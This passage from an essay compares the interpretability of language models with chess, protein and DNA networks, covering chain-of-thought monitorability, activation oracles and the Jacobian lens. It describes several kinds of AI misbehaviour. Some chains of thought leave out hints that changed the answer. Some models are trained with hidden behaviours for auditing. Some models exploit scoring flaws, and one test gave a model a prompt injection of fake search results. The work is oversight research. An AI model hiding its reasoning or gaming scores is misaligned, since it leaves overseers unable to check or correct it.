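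The evidence of planning in Leela, a chess network, resembles the evidence of planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases, researchers found part of a plan inside the network and showed that it affected the output, in examples where their methods worked well. Leela's network has roughly 100 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small. Researchers have found parts of mechanisms in both Leela and GPT-2 small but have fully explained neither.

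### Proteins and DNA

ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, has almost the same design as large language models but is trained on proteins, not text. The models are transformers with up to 15 billion parameters, and their tokens are amino acids, the 20 or so building blocks of proteins. During training, a model is given a protein with some of its amino acids hidden and learns to predict them.

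In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 for a tool called InterPLM. They compared where each feature was active with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-maintained protein database. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to another molecule, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer had a clear match, and they covered only 15 concepts. We would expect this difference if the network stores features in superposition, but the autoencoder also had many more features than the layer had neurons, which gave it more chances to find a match.

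Chiaburu and colleagues report that Gujral and colleagues (2025) also found interpretable features in ESM-2. Gujral's team tested these features with automatic descriptions, as researchers do for language models, and with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Many features were strongly associated with known functions.

A database provides an independent check that researchers seldom have for language models, because biologists made the annotations without looking at the network. However, it can confirm only what biologists already know. A feature that matches nothing in the database may be noise or may represent an unknown biological pattern. A mismatch can also result from a missing annotation. Simon and Zou found a feature that marked a known type of motif in a protein whose database entry didn't mention it.

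Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues at the Arc Institute and elsewhere released in 2025, applies next-token prediction to DNA. It has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Unlike a standard transformer, it combines attention with convolutions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the 7-billion-parameter version found features for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. The researchers checked these features against existing genome annotations.

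Sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in networks that have billions of parameters and do not process human language. As with Claude 3 Sonnet, though, the result is a list of features, and nobody has published anything close to a full account of how Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA.

### Concepts without human names

A network for chess or proteins could be harder to interpret than a language model of the same size, because much of what it has learned may have no name. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so many of the concepts in it already have words. A feature that is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to label, but even a biologist may not be able to interpret one that is active on a particular arrangement of amino acids.

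Olah said in 2020 that networks trained to play Atari video games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, unlike networks trained on photographs. Later that year, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on the game CoinRun and found that the features became easier to interpret as the agents trained on a greater variety of levels. They suggested that a network needs varied training to develop features that people recognise, since a network trained on only a few levels can rely on accidental details. These results from small networks are some evidence that varied training sometimes makes individual features easier to interpret, even though it also increases the number of features that need explaining.

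Colin and colleagues suggest the opposite danger for more capable networks. They think general-purpose image models may perform well partly because they have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. Their experiment is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it directly, since a feature can also be hard to interpret because it poorly describes what the network does.

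The grandmaster study shows that some unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but it used four of the world's best players and concepts chosen partly because another AI system could learn them. It provides little evidence about the concepts that failed this test. Language models may also have unnamed concepts, and researchers who label features by reading a few examples could easily give one a familiar but wrong name. Non-human concepts are therefore a plausible obstacle to interpreting any capable network, and there is no good reason to think that language models have more of them than chess or protein models do.

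### What makes the comparison uneven

These studies weigh strongly against the claim that language models are a special kind of network that needs its own methods. Circuit analysis began with image models and later spread to language models, while sparse autoencoders spread from language models to models of images, proteins and DNA. Superposition appears in InceptionV1, and the protein results suggest that it occurs in protein models too. In every field, researchers can name many features and explain some mechanisms, but much of the network remains unexplained.

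It is much less clear whether language models are harder to interpret in degree. Most of the detailed circuit work outside language comes from networks with about 100 million parameters or fewer. ESM-2 and Evo 2 come in sizes closer to those of modern language models, but researchers have mainly catalogued their features. A detailed account of a curve detector in a small network can't be compared fairly with a rough account of how a much larger model adds numbers.

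Networks also differ in how much they have been studied. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers developed most current methods on transformer language models, and that large studies of superposition and circuits in modern convolutional networks remain scarce. InceptionV1 may therefore look more readable than some newer image networks because a skilled team spent years on it, while few people have studied the newer ones. Barez and colleagues also suggest that convolutional networks may have more modular circuits, because each neuron takes input from only a small area. Any difference in interpretability between InceptionV1 and a language model could therefore come from the design as well as the data.

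A fairer comparison would use transformers of the same size trained on text, images and proteins, with the same kind of sparse autoencoder and the same test of whether a description predicts a feature's activations. Even then, differences in labeling would make the scores hard to compare. A language model can process text examples directly, but in Chiaburu and colleagues' version of the test it needs a caption for each image patch, and it may not have learned enough biology to describe a protein feature. A regular feature could therefore score low because a caption was vague or the model lacked the relevant biology.

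## Whether language gives interpreters an extra source of evidence

Researchers who study a chess or protein network have to find their own words for what they discover, whereas a language model can produce words itself. Language models might therefore differ in kind from other networks by being easier to interpret. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) took a view close to this in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*. They pointed out that older methods mostly offered restricted outputs such as heat maps, while a user can ask a language model why it didn't choose answer (A) and then ask a follow-up question. They saw hallucination, meaning explanations that are wrong or have no basis, as the main obstacle.

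Models learn to explain themselves partly from text in which people explain how people do things. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining the approximate size of the sum with its last digit, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had done a sum, it described carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it had used. Plausible explanations can also make people overconfident, as GPT-4's explanations did when volunteers in Hong and Roth's study tried to predict its answers. A model's words are therefore useful evidence only if something connects them to its computation.

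### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and later forward passes take it as input, so it can be part of the computation. But it doesn't have to be, since a model that can add 2 and 3 in one forward pass may write several lines of working and not use them.

A language model has to write out its steps when a problem takes more consecutive operations than one pass allows, such as tracking five cups through a long list of moves, and a reader can then check those steps. Engels and colleagues say that this limit currently forces ordinary language models to write out their reasoning on complex tasks. They also cite 2026 work by Greenblatt showing that recent models can increasingly combine several facts in a single pass, so fewer problems now require written steps.

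Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are left if there are three boxes of 12 and someone takes five. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", and a researcher changes 36 to 46 before letting it continue. If the model answers 41, it used the written number. If it answers 31, it either didn't need the number or corrected the mistake. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this, and also cut the reasoning short or replaced it with filler. They found that the models' reliance on the text varied widely between tasks, and that larger models tended to rely on it less.

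Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may omit something else that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. These rates are low, but a model can copy a hint without writing out any reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about problems that a model can't solve without writing.

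For many purposes, the text only needs to reveal the fact a reader is looking for. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in 2025, which Engels and colleagues later used. Some tests change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the text how the change affected the model's reasoning. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as those requiring a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can find evidence of one of those solutions. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

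OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. If it can fall from one language model to the next, then using language doesn't guarantee it.

### Readable and unreadable steps

The length of a computation matters less to an interpreter than the length of its unreadable stretches. Opaque serial depth is the serial depth of the longest stretch that doesn't pass through anything people can read. If the tokens in a chain of thought are readable, opaque serial depth can't exceed the depth of a single forward pass, because any longer stretch has to pass through a token. Otherwise, it can grow with every token the model writes. Calculating this depth doesn't show whether the tokens are readable, so researchers have to test that separately.

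Engels and colleagues did this for DiffusionGemma, the Google model that revises a whole block of text at a time. Between revisions, the model passes on a readable draft and, for each position, a vector that people can't read. Each vector is an average of the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog". It can therefore carry alternatives that don't appear in the draft.

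To find out how much these vectors matter, Engels and colleagues removed the information about every token with a probability below 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The researchers then looked at the remaining tokens in replies to 800 real user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or within ten places of it, and so counted as guesses at the final text. This is a generous definition of a guess, but the result suggests that most of the information passed between revisions is readable. If so, the model's opaque serial depth is only slightly greater than that of the corresponding ordinary model.

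The drafts sometimes contain steps that the final text doesn't. For example, Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished series didn't show the digit used in the calculation.

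DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding ordinary model, perhaps partly because it writes the many blocks of a long reply one after another, as an ordinary model writes tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that this finding depends on how Google designed and trained the model. The averaging keeps the vectors close to those of actual tokens, and a model with a different design could lack this constraint. Extensive training that rewards only the final result could also make the intermediate steps much less readable. So a language model has readable intermediate steps only if its designers make it pass its results through words or something close to words.

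### Models trained to describe activations

Researchers can also train one language model to describe another's activations. In LatentQA, a method from 2024, they might tell a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations. They then use these to replace some of the activations in a second copy of the model, and ask the copy how the first model will speak. Training adjusts the copy's weights until it answers such questions correctly. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues trained similar models, called activation oracles, on a wider range of questions. They reported that on all four tasks they tried, their best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

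An oracle can answer in sentences, so it can express relationships that a list of features can't. But it is itself a language model and may fill gaps with general knowledge. For example, if the activations come from a text about the Eiffel Tower, an oracle might report that the model being studied is thinking about France even if the activations contain nothing about France. Even a correct answer, like a successful linear probe, shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

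A natural-language autoencoder provides a partial check. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the description has left something out. A good reconstruction is some evidence for the description, but it doesn't show that every statement in it is true, because a false detail might have little effect on the reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say that methods which produce free text are more expressive than simpler ones but require more computation and are more likely to produce made-up details.

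A tool that gives good descriptions may still fail to help an investigation. In AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models trained to have hidden behaviours, tools that did well when tested alone often didn't help an AI agent find those behaviours. The agent has to decide where to apply a tool and which of its many outputs to believe.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

In a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used the connection a language model already has between its activations and the tokens it writes, rather than training a second model to produce descriptions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates which activations make the model more likely to write each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later.

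A small change to *h*, the vector at some layer and position, affects the final vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian, ∂*h*_final/∂*h*, is a grid of numbers that gives the size of each effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand texts into one grid, *J*, per layer. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

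If each vector had only two numbers, raising the first by 1 might raise the later score of "spider" by 2 on average, and raising the second by 1 might lower it by 1. The activation (3, 1) would then score 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for "spider", ignoring the model's rescaling. The effects are averaged across texts because, in any single text, an activation could raise the score for reasons peculiar to that text.

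The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers included "spider" before the model answered "8". To test whether the model used this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant". An activation with 4 units of the spider vector and 1 of the ant vector would now have 1 and 4, with everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

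The animals had to be swapped at earlier layers than the answers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the spider vector had worked only because it also contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

Another experiment tests more directly whether words have a special role. Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split this representation into a part built from a few of the lens's token vectors and a remainder. The token part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept this swap from affecting the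 token part. In these tasks, a small part of the representation that is closely tied to words has most of the effect on the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this part of the activations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. Much of what the models do bypasses this part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these activations while Sonnet 4.5 was working on a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So we can't expect the lens to explain all of a model's next-token predictions, even when the relevant word is on its list.

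The researchers also removed the ten strongest token vectors at each position across many layers. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. On school mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

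The lens can also suggest explanations that are missing from the model's reply. During a test of Opus 4.5, another AI system gave it invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention the results in its reply. At one position in the text of the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had treated the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text from an outside source.

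### How far to trust the lists

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are connected. Gurnee and colleagues report that some lists make no sense to them and that those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Their swaps also fail fairly often. When they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sixteen types of prompt, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

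Neel Nanda describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) how his team tried to replicate the study on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several findings, at least weakly. But on questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the test couldn't show that the model used the step. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda says the cause could be his team's mistakes or the weaker model.

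Nanda's team also found that when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens listed Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean", each of which is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. The model normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team pushed its activations away from these tokens, it could reply with a list of the health benefits of eggs. This is preliminary evidence that the model represents the need to work out a meaning. A model without a token for such a phrase might represent this need too, but the lens would not show it.

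In his commentary, Nanda concludes that the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He discusses a test in which an automated auditing agent used the lens. The lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and, in some settings, about as well as natural-language autoencoders, but it was much worse at finding cases where a model had exploited flaws in how its work was scored. He adds that the test may have relied on natural-language autoencoders for some of its correct answers, and he isn't sure how reliable those are. Agreement between two readouts is weaker evidence if both depend on the same connection between activations and words.

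### Giving other networks words

Researchers could calculate a Jacobian lens for almost any network, since it needs only derivatives and output scores. The results would be in terms of the network's outputs. An image classifier with a thousand labels could give "husky" or "wolf", a chess network would give moves, and Evo 2 would give letters of DNA. The lens is more informative for a language model because the model's outputs include words for nearly everything people talk about. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models may organise their intermediate results around words because words are their only means of acting. If so, a language model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace, but nobody seems to have tested this.

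The lens can give interpreters evidence in words even when the input isn't language. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw amino-acid sequence of a protein, the lens listed words for what the protein does. The network had learned about both proteins and English, so it could connect the two.

Engineers could give a separate protein or image network the same kind of help by attaching a language model to it. Singh and colleagues had already proposed using language as a bridge between people and images, DNA or chemical compounds. Models that answer questions about photographs often work this way, with a trained connection that passes an image network's activations to a language model. For ESM-2, the training examples could come from the expert annotations in Swiss-Prot. The attached model would then describe the protein network's activations as an activation oracle describes a language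 model's, with the same risk of producing plausible but false descriptions. The advantage language models have in trained descriptions therefore seems to be one of convenience. Their describer can start as a copy of the network it describes, whereas an attached model has to learn the connection from examples.

Attaching a language model to, say, a protein network wouldn't provide a useful chain of thought, because a comment written after the network makes its prediction can't have influenced that prediction. Engineers would have to rebuild the network so that its intermediate results passed through text, which might make its predictions less accurate. However, readable intermediate steps don't have to be in ordinary language. A chess program that searches through possible moves can print the lines of play it considered, and a player can follow them without explanation.

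Small language models may not have the advantage either. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large commercial models, and they don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich set of concepts ready to name, a smaller set or none. In their experiments, larger models were generally more reliable at keeping a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence. The ability to put intermediate results into words may therefore depend on size as well as on language.
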